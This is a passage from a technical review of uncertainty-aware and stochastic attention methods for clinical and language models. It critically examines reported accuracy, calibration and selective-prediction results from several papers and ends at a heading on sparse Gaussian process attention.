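Heo and colleagues used three sets of records. PhysioNet, with 4,000 intensive-care stays, supplied four tasks: predicting death, a stay of under three days, a cardiac condition, and recovery from surgery. The second set was South Korean health check-ups of 3,699 people, a third of whom were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. The third had 22,395 intensive-care records for predicting sepsis. They randomly split each set into training, validation and test data five times. The table gives mean AUROC with the paper's margins.

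| Task | RETAIN | Same noise level for all patients | Uncertainty-aware attention | UA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.765 ± 0.02 | 0.776 ± 0.01 | 0.783 ± 0.02 | 0.777 ± 0.02 |
| Stay under three days | 0.852 ± 0.02 | 0.857 ± 0.02 | 0.863 ± 0.02 | 0.858 ± 0.01 |
| Cardiac condition | 0.949 ± 0.01 | 0.952 ± 0.01 | 0.956 ± 0.01 | 0.961 ± 0.01 |
| Recovery from surgery | 0.883 ± 0.01 | 0.890 ± 0.01 | 0.905 ± 0.01 | 0.907 ± 0.01 |
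| Pancreatic cancer | 0.853 ± 0.01 | 0.853 ± 0.03 | 0.860 ± 0.01 | 0.864 ± 0.02 |
| Sepsis | 0.797 ± 0.01 | 0.802 ± 0.01 | 0.802 ± 0.01 | 0.811 ± 0.01 |

What the paper labels 95% confidence intervals overlap for RETAIN and uncertainty-aware attention on five of the six tasks, all except recovery from surgery. They therefore do not support the paper's claim that the gains over RETAIN are significant on all datasets. The intervals for the version with shared variances overlap with those for uncertainty-aware attention on all six tasks, and that version was ahead by 0.0002 on sepsis, although the paper calls it "significantly worse".

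Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good, and comparing the models within each split could have detected smaller differences. The new method had the higher mean on every task, but four of the six tasks use the same 4,000 patients, so the six results are not independent. Only RETAIN with Bernoulli attention was clearly worse, coming last on every task.

The calibration results are stronger. Here is the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points:

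| Task | RETAIN | Same noise level for all patients | Uncertainty-aware attention | UA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 7.23 ± 0.56 | 5.03 ± 0.94 | 4.22 ± 0.82 | 4.41 ± 0.52 |
| Stay under three days | 2.04 ± 0.56 | 2.74 ± 1.44 | 1.43 ± 0.53 | 1.68 ± 0.16 |
| Cardiac condition | 5.70 ± 1.56 | 3.55 ± 0.56 | 3.33 ± 0.96 | 2.66 ± 0.16 |
| Recovery from surgery | 4.89 ± 0.97 | 4.87 ± 1.46 | 4.46 ± 0.73 | 3.98 ± 0.59 |
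| Pancreatic cancer | 5.45 ± 0.79 | 4.51 ± 0.72 | 3.61 ± 0.55 | 3.22 ± 0.69 |
| Sepsis | 3.05 ± 0.56 | 2.04 ± 0.62 | 1.78 ± 0.41 | 2.04 ± 0.62 |

Uncertainty-aware attention is better calibrated than RETAIN by a clear margin for death, pancreatic cancer and sepsis. On the other three tasks the intervals overlap.

Much of the improvement remains when all patients share the same noise variances. Shared variances alone lowered the ECE for death from 7.23 to 5.03, almost three-quarters of the total gain, and produced about four-fifths of the gain for sepsis. The intervals for shared and patient-specific variances overlap on every task.

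One likely reason is that averaging over noisy runs makes predictions less extreme. In the example with log-odds of 0 and 2, the average probability is 0.69, whereas fixed log-odds of 1 give 0.73. Temperature scaling has a similar effect with a single fitted number. The paper does not compare its method with temperature scaling or a deep ensemble, so it does not show that calibration required noise in the attention weights.

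In the reviews NIPS published with the paper in 2018, one reviewer thought that testing the method only on RETAIN was somewhat limited. The same reviewer noted that hospitals measure patients at irregular intervals, which confounds the uncertainty estimate. If the variance rises when nobody has recorded urine output for a while, the rise may reflect the staff's routine as much as the patient's condition.

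### Checking the weights against clinicians

Heo and colleagues reviewed one intensive-care patient's case with a physician to see whether the variances make medical sense. Staff had just put the patient on a ventilator. The patient's Glasgow coma score, which measures consciousness, had dropped from 15 to 10, and temperature and heart rate had also fallen. The physician considered the ventilator and the coma score the important signs.

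Uncertainty-aware attention emphasised both with little noise. It also emphasised the heart rate of 57, slightly below the normal range, but gave that weight high variance, which suits a sign that is worrying but not decisive. The weight on urine output, whose previous value was missing, also had high variance. RETAIN instead emphasised the systolic and diastolic blood pressures, which were normal. The example shows what a useful display would look like, but it covers a single patient whom the researchers selected.

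A larger comparison used records from a man and a woman in each of ten age groups. Clinicians marked the meaningful entries, on average 132 per record. Uncertainty-aware attention selected 87% of these entries and correctly left out 82% of the others, compared with 75% and 68% for RETAIN. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, which measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The comparison also tested only which entries the model selected, not the variances.

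The appendix describes a more direct test, in which the team corrupted the mortality prediction data by either adding Gaussian noise or raising the share of missing values from 92% to 97%.

| AUROC for death | Original data | Added noise | 97% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN | 0.765 | 0.769 | 0.713 |
| Uncertainty-aware attention | 0.783 | 0.787 | 0.737 |
| UA+ | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.764 |

All three models scored slightly higher on the noisy data than on the original, so either the added noise was mild or differences of 0.01 are within chance. With extra missing values, RETAIN lost 0.052 and uncertainty-aware attention lost 0.046, while UA+ lost only 0.013. The output noise that UA+ adds apparently protected the model more in this test than the noise in the attention did.

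### Letting the model answer "I don't know"

Heo and colleagues also tested withholding uncertain predictions. They ran each model 30 times per patient and withheld the prediction when the standard deviation across runs exceeded a threshold. They ran RETAIN with Monte Carlo dropout so that its predictions would vary too. They set the thresholds so that each model gave correct predictions for 70% of all patients.

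On sepsis, UA+ gave wrong answers for 0.17% of patients, uncertainty-aware attention for 0.80%, and RETAIN for 2.51%. On pancreatic cancer, the relative difference was smaller, with 14.32% wrong for uncertainty-aware attention and 17.54% for RETAIN. Uncertainty-aware attention declined to answer for 15.68% of people in the cancer task, and about one in six of its remaining answers was still wrong.

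The sepsis figures are less impressive than they look because about 88% of those patients did not have sepsis. A model could reach 70% correct answers by answering only for patients who were clearly well. Judging whether the model would be useful in a hospital requires knowing how it handled the septic patients.

For deaths, the appendix counts some of the cases that the models withheld:

| Withheld predictions | False alarms | Missed deaths | Correctly predicted deaths |
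|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN with dropout | 14 | 14 | 8 |
| Uncertainty-aware attention | 7 | 22 | 10 |
| UA+ | 8 | 21 | 9 |

The three models withheld nearly the same number of wrong predictions, 28 for RETAIN and 29 for each of the other two. Uncertainty-aware attention withheld more of the predictions that would have missed a death, which is the more serious mistake. With counts this small the difference could be chance, but it would matter if a larger study confirmed it.

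None of these experiments used patients unlike those in the training data. The network computes $\sigma(x)$ with the same kind of learned function it uses for the attention weights, and nothing in the method makes $\sigma(x)$ larger for an unfamiliar patient. Dropout is the only part of the method that might increase the estimated uncertainty for such a patient, and it has the weaknesses described earlier.

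### The Korean diabetes study

The closest thing to an independent replication had a less favourable result. In *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) used 127 variables from a national health survey of 33,065 Koreans to identify which of them had been diagnosed with diabetes. They deliberately left fasting blood glucose among the inputs. Since doctors diagnose diabetes largely from glucose, a good measure of importance should rank it near the top.

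They compared models with one attention layer and with twenty, each with and without learned noise in the scores. They measured how concentrated the weights were using the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared weights. It is 1 if one variable has all the weight, and $1/127\approx0.008$ if all 127 variables have equal weight. They also trained each model on ten overlapping portions of the data and correlated the resulting weights.

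| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Herfindahl index | Correlation of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 0.977 | not given | – | – |
| One attention layer | 0.948 | 0.0180 | 0.236 | 0.01 |
| One layer, learned noise | 0.965 | 0.0148 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Twenty layers | 0.968 | 0.0171 | 0.048 | 0.10 |
| Twenty layers, learned noise | 0.976 | 0.0142 | 0.01 | 0.66 |

Learned noise lowered the Brier score by almost a fifth. The AUROC also rose, so part of this improvement probably comes from better ranking of patients rather than better calibration. No version with attention had a higher AUROC than the network without attention.

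Without noise, models trained on mostly the same people produced attention weights with almost no correlation. Learned noise raised the correlation to 0.99 for one layer, but this may be because the weights were nearly equal. Their Herfindahl index was 0.01, close to the value for equal weights.

Kim and colleagues report that the largest weight in the one-layer model was 0.050, for the amount of walking. If the other 126 variables shared the rest equally, the index would be $0.05^2+0.95^2/126\approx0.0097$, which matches the reported 0.01. The model therefore weighted walking heavily and almost all the other variables about equally. One variable with a much larger weight than the rest in every portion of the data can produce a high correlation by itself. Fasting glucose was not among the top six variables of any attention model, although it ranked second, after age, by conventional statistics.

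The even weights have a plausible cause in the training objective. Where Heo and colleagues' penalty on the scores vanishes, Kim and colleagues kept one that pulls the distribution of each score toward a fixed normal distribution. In its standard form, from the variational auto-encoder, the penalty for one score is

$$\text{KL}=\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-\ln\sigma^2-1\big),$$

which is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. If every score has a mean of 0, softmax has no reason to prefer one variable to another.

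For fasting glucose to receive half of the total weight, its score must exceed each of the other 126 by $\ln126\approx4.8$. At full strength, the penalty for this is about 11.7 nats per person. Predicting a 50% chance of diabetes for everyone gives a loss of only 0.69 nats per person, so no gain in accuracy could offset the penalty for concentrating the weight on glucose. Kim and colleagues suggest weakening the penalty, but point out that there is no clear criterion for choosing its strength when the aim is a good explanation.

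Training can fail without a penalty on the scores, because the noise can shrink unchecked. It can also fail if the penalty is strong, because the weights then hardly depend on the data and so become steady.

Two details of the study weaken its evidence against attention in general. Kim and colleagues scaled observed values to lie between 0 and 1 but coded missing ones as 99,999, and their models multiply attention weights by these inputs. A weight of 0.01 therefore adds at most 0.01 to the sum for an observed value but about 1,000 for a missing one. All but six of the variables had missing values, so the weights may partly reflect the need to suppress these huge numbers. The researchers acknowledge that the coding is not robust. They also left out the uncertainty about network parameters that Heo and colleagues represent with dropout, so they tested the general idea rather than the same model.

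The paper's interpretation of the calibration plots is also wrong. For the models with learned noise, most points lay above the diagonal, which means that more people had diabetes than the models predicted. The models therefore underestimated the risk, but the paper describes this as overestimation.

### The cardiac surgery network

In *Paying attention to cardiac surgical risk*, Penny-Dimri, Bergmeir and colleagues (2023) developed a model with a similar name, an "uncertainty-aware attention network", using data from 153,932 heart operations in Australia. They describe it as the first of its kind and do not cite the 2018 paper. Its attention weights are not random, and the uncertainty comes from the output. The weights let the network use whatever measurements a patient has, without filling in the missing ones.

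The network predicts a beta distribution over possible risks between 0 and 1. Its two parameters behave like counts of patients with and without the event. Parameters of 2 and 8 give an average risk of 20% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Parameters of 20 and 80 give the same average, but a standard deviation of only 4 points. The distribution can therefore express the amount of evidence separately from the risk. One version of the model, called a posterior network, also adjusts these counts by how common similar patients were in training.

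Penny-Dimri and colleagues tested the models on 7,343 operations at a hospital in Boston. The populations differed noticeably. For example, 52% of the Boston patients had a history of irregular heartbeat, compared with 17% in Australia. Although only 14 of the 41 input variables were available in Boston, the network reached an AUROC of 0.78 for death within 30 days. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, also reached 0.78, and Bayesian logistic regression 0.75. Among patients for whom the network was confident that the risk differed from the baseline, its AUROC was 0.82.

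Its estimates of epistemic uncertainty were poor. The researchers measured how well low uncertainty identified correct predictions, where 0.5 is chance. The paper's table gives 0.57 for the basic network and 0.64 for the version with a posterior network, compared with 0.79 for an ensemble of XGBoost models and 0.88 for the same ensemble after filling in missing values. (The text gives somewhat different numbers, including 0.84 for the best ensemble.) The network did little better than chance after a change of hospital and country, when its uncertainty estimates should have shown that the data were unfamiliar.

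By contrast, the paper calls the calibration of aleatoric uncertainty excellent, with scores at or close to 1.00 for every model. A score of 1.00 would mean that every correct prediction had higher confidence than every wrong one. Reversing the low-confidence predictions would then give the right answer for every patient, which is hard to believe of a model with an AUROC of 0.78.

The models' Brier scores, however, were worse than a constant prediction would achieve. Only 2% of the Boston patients died, so predicting a 2% risk for everybody would give a score of about 0.02. The attention network scored 0.22, and the best model scored 0.12. This is probably because the team trained the models on data rebalanced to even out the numbers of deaths and survivals. One patient whom the paper presents as having baseline risk received a predicted probability of death of 0.5. The network ranks patients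 usefully, but its output needs recalibration before a surgeon can read it as a risk.

### What has extended or replaced the method

*Cost-effective Interactive Attention Learning with Neural Attention Process* (Heo, Park and colleagues, 2020), by some of the 2018 team, addresses the misplaced weights more directly by letting people correct them. An annotator marks each of a patient's weights as "attend", "do not attend" or "don't know". A second network condenses these marks into a random vector, which guides the attention for other patients without retraining. The vector has a standard normal prior, so this model has a working penalty on its noise, but the penalty applies to the summary of the corrections and not to the attention scores. To save the annotators' time, the system can first show them the cases where it is most uncertain or where a correction would change the prediction most.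 The corrections supply information about individual measurements that final outcomes lack, but they require expert labour.

Other clinical work kept the learned variance but moved it out of the attention weights. *Clinical Risk Prediction with Temporal Probabilistic Asymmetric Multi-Task Learning* (2020) trains a model on several outcomes at once. It uses the uncertainty of each outcome's internal representation at each time to control how much one prediction task learns from another. *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a system for medical language models, describes attention that penalises uncertain words as an optional extra, but did not include it in its experiments. Its reported results come from Monte Carlo dropout, calibration and declining to answer.

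A recent alternative needs no learned noise. Chatzis and Papadoulas (2026), in *Lévy Attention*, keep the normaliser that softmax discards and use it as a measure of evidence. They scale queries and keys to length one, so that a long query cannot inflate it. They also compute how much the attended values differ from one another, weighted by attention, and call this disagreement. If the layer averaged a random sample of values instead of all of them, with more samples where there is more evidence, its output would have a typical error of about

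$$\hat\sigma\approx\sqrt{\frac{\text{disagreement}}{\text{evidence}}} .$$

The disagreement follows from the layer's formula, so training has no separate variance to shrink or inflate. The patient with eight similar lactate readings would have a disagreement near zero, as one would want, even though their attention entropy was at its maximum.

Whether these quantities predict real errors is a separate matter. Chatzis and Papadoulas forecast measurements in PhysioNet, the database behind four of the 2018 tasks, and in sparse records from American weather stations. They report the rank correlation between each signal and the size of the forecast error:

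| Signal | Intensive-care records | Weather stations |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of evidence | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Disagreement | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Both combined | 0.12 | 0.49 |

Adding the amount of evidence to the disagreement signal made it worse on the hospital data, where the amount of evidence was uninformative, but helped slightly on the sparser weather data. Squared error on the hospital data was only 2% higher than with ordinary attention. In tests on a dense and a sparse dataset, disagreement was better than 20 runs of Monte Carlo dropout at picking out the forecasts to discard.

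Measuring disagreement by the weighted variance of the values does not solve the problem Heo and colleagues began with. Suppose a sensor has slipped, and the model puts 99% of the weight on that sensor's false reading of 2 and 1% on a correct reading of −1. The variance is then 0.09, compared with 2.25 for an even split, so the model appears more certain because it puts most of the weight on the wrong reading.

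Recent methods for transformers also tend not to change how the model is trained. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang, 2026) randomises the weights of a trained model and tunes a single number that sets the amount of noise. *UAT-LITE* (2026) adjusts a trained model's attention according to the uncertainty of each word, and still benefits from temperature scaling afterwards.

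## Random attention weights in transformers

Uncertainty-aware attention was built for a recurrent network with one list of visit weights. A transformer has dozens or hundreds of tables of weights, and most people start from a pretrained model. Two methods from 2020 and 2021 train or fine-tune transformers with random attention weights, while more recent ones add the uncertainty to a model after training. Unlike temperature scaling, all of these methods could in principle change which cases the model treats as uncertain, but it is less clear that they do so in practice.

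### Drawing weights that sum to one

Drawing each attention weight from a normal distribution works poorly, because some weights come out negative and the weights do not sum to one. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Attention Modules*, tried this for image captioning and found that training easily broke down. The Dirichlet distribution produces positive weights that sum to one, but its draws are hard to express as a simple function of the parameters and independent noise, which makes the training gradients unreliable.

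Fan and colleagues instead multiply each exponentiated score by a random positive factor $\eta_j$ with an average of 1, and then normalise:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}\eta_j}{\sum_l e^{s_l}\eta_l}.$$

In one version the factor follows a lognormal distribution, $\eta_j=e^{\sigma\epsilon_j-\sigma^2/2}$, where $\epsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. The term $\sigma^2/2$ cancels in the normalisation, so this is the same as adding Gaussian noise to the score before softmax. The other version uses the Weibull distribution,

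$$\eta_j=\frac{(-\ln(1-u_j))^{1/k}}{\Gamma(1+1/k)},$$

where $u_j$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which here keeps the average at 1. A larger $k$ means less noise. The standard deviation of the factor is 23% at $k=5$, 12% at $k=10$ and only 0.13% at $k=1{,}000$.

For the hospital patient from the first section, one draw with $k=5$ might look like this:

| Measurement | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Random factor | Product | New weight | Weight without noise |
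|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 7.39 | 0.81 | 5.96 | 0.569 | 0.665 |
| Blood pressure | 2.72 | 1.29 | 3.50 | 0.334 | 0.245 |
| Temperature | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.097 | 0.090 |

The predicted risk falls from 35% to 31%. Other draws give other risks, and their spread serves as the measure of uncertainty.

Power-grid operators need similar estimates for electricity demand. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the attention scores, with a single learned noise level that starts at 0.01. In the paper's ablation test, the noise lowered the continuous ranked probability score by 4.8% beyond what Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian layers had achieved. This score measures error in forecasts that take the form of distributions.

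### A prior built from the keys

Heo and colleagues' penalty on the noisy scores vanished, while Kim and colleagues' fixed prior made the weights almost equal. Fan and colleagues use a prior that depends on the input. A small network computes a share $\alpha_j$ for each key from the keys alone, without the query, and the shares sum to one. In image captioning, these shares represent how important each image region is before the model has written any words. The query then moves the weights away from the prior at each step.

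Training maximises the usual fit to the outcomes minus the KL divergence from the prior to the distribution of the unnormalised weights. For the Weibull version with a gamma prior, the part of this penalty that depends on the scores is

$$\sum_j\big(\beta e^{s_j}-\alpha_j s_j\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant chosen by the designers. It is lowest when $e^{s_j}=\alpha_j/\beta$, and the attention weights then equal the prior shares. A prior that already favours fasting glucose would therefore not punish a diabetes model for concentrating on it.

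The penalty also affects the overall level of the scores, which ordinary softmax training does not constrain. Because the shares sum to one, adding a constant to every score lowers the penalty until the normaliser reaches $1/\beta$. But this target is the same for every patient, so the normaliser still does not measure how much evidence there is.

The noise level $k$ is also a fixed setting, so training cannot shrink it to zero. This avoids one weakness of the 2018 method, but it also means $k$ cannot vary from patient to patient.

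The gains were mostly small. In English–German-style translation tests on the IWSLT benchmark, the BLEU score rose from 32.77 to 33.81. On questions about photographs, accuracy hardly changed for clean images (66.95% to 67.02%) but rose from 61.25% to 62.89% when the team added noise to the image features. The share of answers that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain rose from 70.0% to 71.2% on clean images and from 65.3% to 66.8% on noisy ones.

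Random weights probably did not cause all of these improvements. For a single best prediction, Fan and colleagues replace the random factors with their average of 1, which turns the layer back into ordinary softmax attention. The accuracy gains must therefore come from how the noise and the prior affect training. For the photograph questions, they set $k$ to 1,000, so the factors varied by only about 0.13%, and they set it to 500 or more on five of ten language tasks. Variation that small can hardly explain a better uncertainty score, though the prior might.

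### Letting the noise depend on the input

Much the same team removed the fixed noise level a year later. *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) treats the random attention weights of all layers as one chain, in which draws in early layers affect the distributions in later ones. The prior is a series of gamma distributions, with shares computed from each layer's keys. The model draws its weights from Weibull distributions whose scale and noise level both depend on the input. It sets both by combining the current scores with information that a second, non-random path carries from the top layer down to the first.

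The noise level of each weight has the form

$$k_j=\rho\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{h_j}\big)+e^{s_j},$$

where $h_j$ comes from the non-random path and $\rho$ is a constant. Because $k_j$ contains the exponentiated score, a measurement with a high score has less relative noise by default. Without the first term, the factors for lactate, blood pressure and temperature in the table above would have standard deviations of 16%, 40% and 100%. The learned term can offset this pattern, but a slipped sensor with a high score would start out looking reliable.

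Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer for classifying and analysing text, with random attention weights and tested it on data from a different source. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, the random weights reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on the unfamiliar source from 7.0 to 5.1 percentage points and raised accuracy from 73.5% to 74.3%. ECE improved in 11 of 12 comparisons across three tasks and two language models. The comparisons did not include temperature scaling or a deep ensemble, so it is unclear whether a simpler correction would have done as well. The random weights also increased the time per training step from 0.26 to 0.41 seconds for a smaller relative of BERT.

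### Damping the scores of a finished model

*UAT-LITE* works with a trained BERT model and changes none of its parameters. It runs the model $M$ times, usually ten, with dropout switched on. For each word $j$, it records the embedding $z_j$, the vector that represents the word at the model's input, and defines the word's uncertainty as the average standard deviation of its $d$ entries over the runs:

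$$U_j=\frac1d\sum_{r=1}^{d}\text{Std}_m\big(z_{j,r}^{(m)}\big).$$

It then multiplies each attention score $s_{ij}$, between the query of word $i$ and the key of word $j$, by a factor that shrinks as the uncertainty grows:

$$\tilde s_{ij}=s_{ij}\,e^{-\lambda u_{ij}},$$

with $\lambda=0.5$ in the main tests. Each run uses the uncertainty estimated from the runs before it. The first two runs therefore have no damping, since a spread needs at least two samples.

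Suppose a word has an uncertainty of 0.4, so that the factor is $e^{-0.2}\approx0.82$, and it competes for attention with one other word, which has a score of 0:

| Score of the uncertain word | Damped score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| −2 | −1.64 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The damping lowers a positive score, as intended, but raises a negative score towards zero, so the uncertain word receives more attention. The paper's appendix describes the damping as equivalent to subtracting a penalty on a logarithmic scale, which is true only for positive scores because a negative number has no real logarithm. *MedBayes-Lite*, which has the same lead author, describes a version that subtracts the penalty from the score itself. This would turn −2 into −2.2 and lower the weight in both rows.

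The example uses the key variant, in which $u_{ij}=U_j$ and the damping depends on the word that supplies the evidence. The default is the query variant, with $u_{ij}=U_i$, which shrinks every score in a row by the same factor and so makes the row's weights more even, much as temperature scaling inside the attention layer would. For the hospital patient, a factor of 0.82 would change the weights from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12. The default therefore makes an uncertain word spread its attention more widely but does not reduce the attention it receives from other words. The paper nevertheless describes the method as giving unstable words less weight.

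The researchers also tried damping the query and key together, the values alone, or all three. Damping the keys gave the lowest ECE on two of three tasks but sharply reduced accuracy on the third. Damping the values best preserved accuracy. It is also the most direct way to limit a doubtful word's contribution, because shrinking a value has the same effect whether the score is positive or negative.

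Another problem is that the uncertainty $U_j$ depends on the size of the word's embedding entries. Dropout at a rate of 10% sets each entry to zero with probability 0.1 and divides the others by 0.9, so an entry of size $|e|$ has a standard deviation of $|e|/3$. Over many runs, $U_j$ approaches one third of the average size of the word's entries. That number does not depend on whether the word's meaning is clear in context, and there is no reason for it to track how much the model has learned about, say, a rare drug.

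The researchers checked for such an artefact and found almost no correlation between $U_j$ and the length of the embedding. But BERT rescales its embeddings to similar lengths before applying dropout, and with ten runs, chance may account for much of the remaining difference between words. Another check also suggests a large role for chance. Multiplying all the embeddings by a constant should roughly preserve the order of the words' uncertainties, but the rank correlation between the old and new values was only 0.10 to 0.23. On one task $U_j$ rose with the entropy of the model's prediction (rank correlation 0.37), but on another the correlation was −0.02.

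### Comparison with simpler methods

The main tests use three language tasks: deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question (SQuAD 2.0), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a film-review sentence is positive (SST-2). The table gives the ECE, where lower is better.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.1868 | 0.0816 | 0.0531 | 0.1072 |
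| UAT-LITE | 0.1647 | 0.0638 | 0.0608 | 0.0964 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ten runs | 0.1600 | 0.0565 | 0.0501 | 0.0889 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0788 | 0.0148 | 0.0163 | 0.0366 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0.0760 | 0.0201 | 0.0191 | 0.0384 |

UAT-LITE lowers the average calibration error by about 10%, although its abstract reports about 20%. It worsens calibration on SST-2. Plain Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of runs does better on all three tasks, and temperature scaling does far better still.

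UAT-LITE does beat Monte Carlo dropout with the same dropout rates and no damping, which has an average ECE of 0.116. This suggests that damping offsets some of the harm from those rates, but a user could choose lower rates instead. The largest improvements in the paper, such as a 52% reduction on SQuAD 2.0, come from single runs in which the starting ECE was 0.130 instead of 0.187. In a similar single-run test, the method made the largest BERT model's calibration worse.

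UAT-LITE is also slow. It took 1,427 milliseconds to process a batch of 32 texts, 22.7 times as long as ordinary BERT, which took 62.9 milliseconds. Temperature scaling added less than a millisecond.

### Combining damping with temperature scaling

The researchers accept that temperature scaling calibrates better than UAT-LITE on familiar data, but they say the two methods act at different stages, so a user can apply both. Temperature scaling corrects the output after the model has gathered its evidence, whereas UAT-LITE changes how the model gathers it and provides a signal for each word.

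This is a reasonable defence, but it implies that the combination should beat temperature scaling alone on some measure. Its average ECE is slightly worse. Selective prediction is a fairer test, because temperature scaling barely changes which cases a model ranks as most doubtful. If damping the scores improved that ranking, it would provide a benefit that no output correction could.

For SQuAD 2.0, the table shows the results when the model answers only if its confidence exceeds 90%. The last column is the area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better), which measures how well confidence ranks the answers across all thresholds.

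| Method | Share answered | Accuracy on those | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47% | 70% | 0.3186 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 39% | 70% | 0.3150 |
| UAT-LITE | 41% | 70% | 0.3177 |
| Temperature scaling | 0% | – | 0.3186 |
| UAT-LITE with temperature scaling | 0% | – | 0.3177 |

A model that is right only 70% of the time when it is over 90% confident is overconfident, and someone relying on the threshold would be better off with no answers. The paper nevertheless counts UAT-LITE's higher coverage as an advantage over temperature scaling. Across SQuAD 2.0, MNLI and four datasets chosen to differ from the training data, the combination had a better area under the curve than temperature scaling on two, by less than 0.001 each time, and a worse one on the other four.

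One result does show a real change in the model's decisions, on HANS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not always follow from the first. Among pairs with heavy word overlap where the second sentence did not follow, BERT was right 18% of the time, UAT-LITE 30% and the combination 35%. Overall accuracy on HANS stayed at 48%, however, so the model lost about as much on pairs where the second sentence did follow. It had mostly become more likely to answer that the second sentence does not follow.

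The medical tests add little evidence. MedQA consists of four-choice exam questions for American doctors, and BERT got 24.6% right, about what random guessing would achieve. UAT-LITE with temperature scaling reached 25.1% with an ECE of 0.007, but a model that knows no medicine can be perfectly calibrated on such a test by giving every answer a 25% chance. On PubMedQA, where the model answers yes, no or maybe from research abstracts, UAT-LITE lowered the ECE from 0.114 to 0.103 and raised accuracy from 62% to 64% in a single run. The researchers describe these tests as a check on transfer to a new domain, not as clinical validation.

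*MedBayes-Lite* does not fill the gap because its medical tests did not use the damping. Its abstract reports that temperature scaling matches the method's calibration with less computation and that deep ensembles rank cases by risk better.

### What a change to attention can add

Unlike temperature scaling, random attention can assign different uncertainty to two patients with the same output scores, because their predictions may depend on the attention weights to different degrees. The best evidence that this helps comes from the method of Yadav and colleagues.

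Their method treats a row of attention weights as probabilities. It draws $\nu$ inputs at random according to those weights and averages their values, so each new weight is the share of draws that fell on that input. The result equals the ordinary output on average, and for a single number per value its variance is

$$\frac1\nu\sum_j a_j\,(v_j-\text{output})^2 .$$

The sum is large when the model divides its attention among inputs with different values. For the hospital patient it is 0.95, so using nine draws gives the output a standard deviation of about 0.33. One standard deviation either way corresponds to a risk between 28% and 42%. Yadav and colleagues choose $\nu$ so that the random deviations are about as large as the model's errors on held-out data.

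The team tested random attention on three-day forecasts from ClimaX, a weather forecasting transformer. Their measure of miscalibration is zero when the actual weather falls evenly among the sampled forecasts. It was 0.047 for random attention and between 0.11 and 0.24 for five other methods. Rescaling the spread of the other methods' forecasts with a fitted temperature lowered their scores to between 0.041 and 0.106, and only one then did better than random attention. Finding $\nu$ took three minutes, while preparing the other methods took between 14 hours and 12 days.

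Unlike the tests of UAT-LITE, this comparison suggests that attention can usefully distinguish between cases in ways that a single output correction does not. However, the average of the random forecasts correlated slightly less well with the actual weather (0.957) than the ordinary forecast did (0.968). The intervals were the narrowest of all, but partly because they covered only 80% of outcomes instead of the intended 90%. The experiments tested only predictions of quantities, so they do not establish the same benefit for a yes-or-no outcome such as death.

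The method works best when the underlying network is accurate. On a table of protein measurements, where the network's errors were large, Monte Carlo dropout was better calibrated than this method. As with the disagreement measure of Chatzis and Papadoulas, the spread stays small when nearly all the weight falls on one false reading. Because $\nu$ is fixed for all patients, the method has no mechanism for widening the spread when a patient is unlike the training data. Gaussian process attention tries to provide one.

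## Attention as Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from limited observations. For each new point, it returns an estimate and a variance, which grows with the point's distance from the observations. This property is called distance awareness. Several research groups have rebuilt attention layers as Gaussian processes to give transformers distance awareness, which random attention weights alone do not provide.

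For this to help a clinician, the distance should be measured from the patients in the training data, but some designs measure it only from the other parts of the same patient's record.

### Posterior mean and variance

Before seeing any data, a Gaussian process assumes that the function's values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution, usually with mean zero. A kernel $K(x,x')$ sets their covariance, so nearby points have similar values. Suppose someone observes the values $y$ at a set of keys, each with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\mathbf K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the keys, $\kappa$ the list of kernel values between a query $q$ and each key, and $I$ the identity matrix. The estimate and its variance are then

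$$m(q)=\kappa^\top(\mathbf K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y,\qquad \text{Var}(q)=K(q,q)-\kappa^\top(\mathbf K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\kappa .$$

In the variance, the first term is the uncertainty before any observations, and the second is the part that the observations remove.

The earlier example had one past patient at 0 who survived (value 0) and one at 1 who died (value 1). With a kernel of width 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the results are:

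| New patient | Weighted average, as in attention | Gaussian process mean | Gaussian process variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.99993 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

For the patient at 10, the variance returns to its starting value of 1, since the two past patients provide almost no information. The mean also returns to its starting value of 0, which someone who ignored the variance would misread as certain survival. Models of yes-or-no outcomes therefore usually apply the Gaussian process to the log-odds, where 0 means a 50% risk.

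The variance also depends on the number of observations, which softmax can discard. The variance is 0.09 after one reading exactly at the query and 0.005 after twenty.

But the variance formula does not include the observed values $y$. If both past patients had died, the variance at 0.6 would still be 0.09. The variance of a Gaussian process with fixed settings therefore depends on how much data lies nearby, regardless of whether the data agree. A false reading from a slipped sensor gets a low variance if its key is close to earlier keys.

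### Sparse Gaussian process attention

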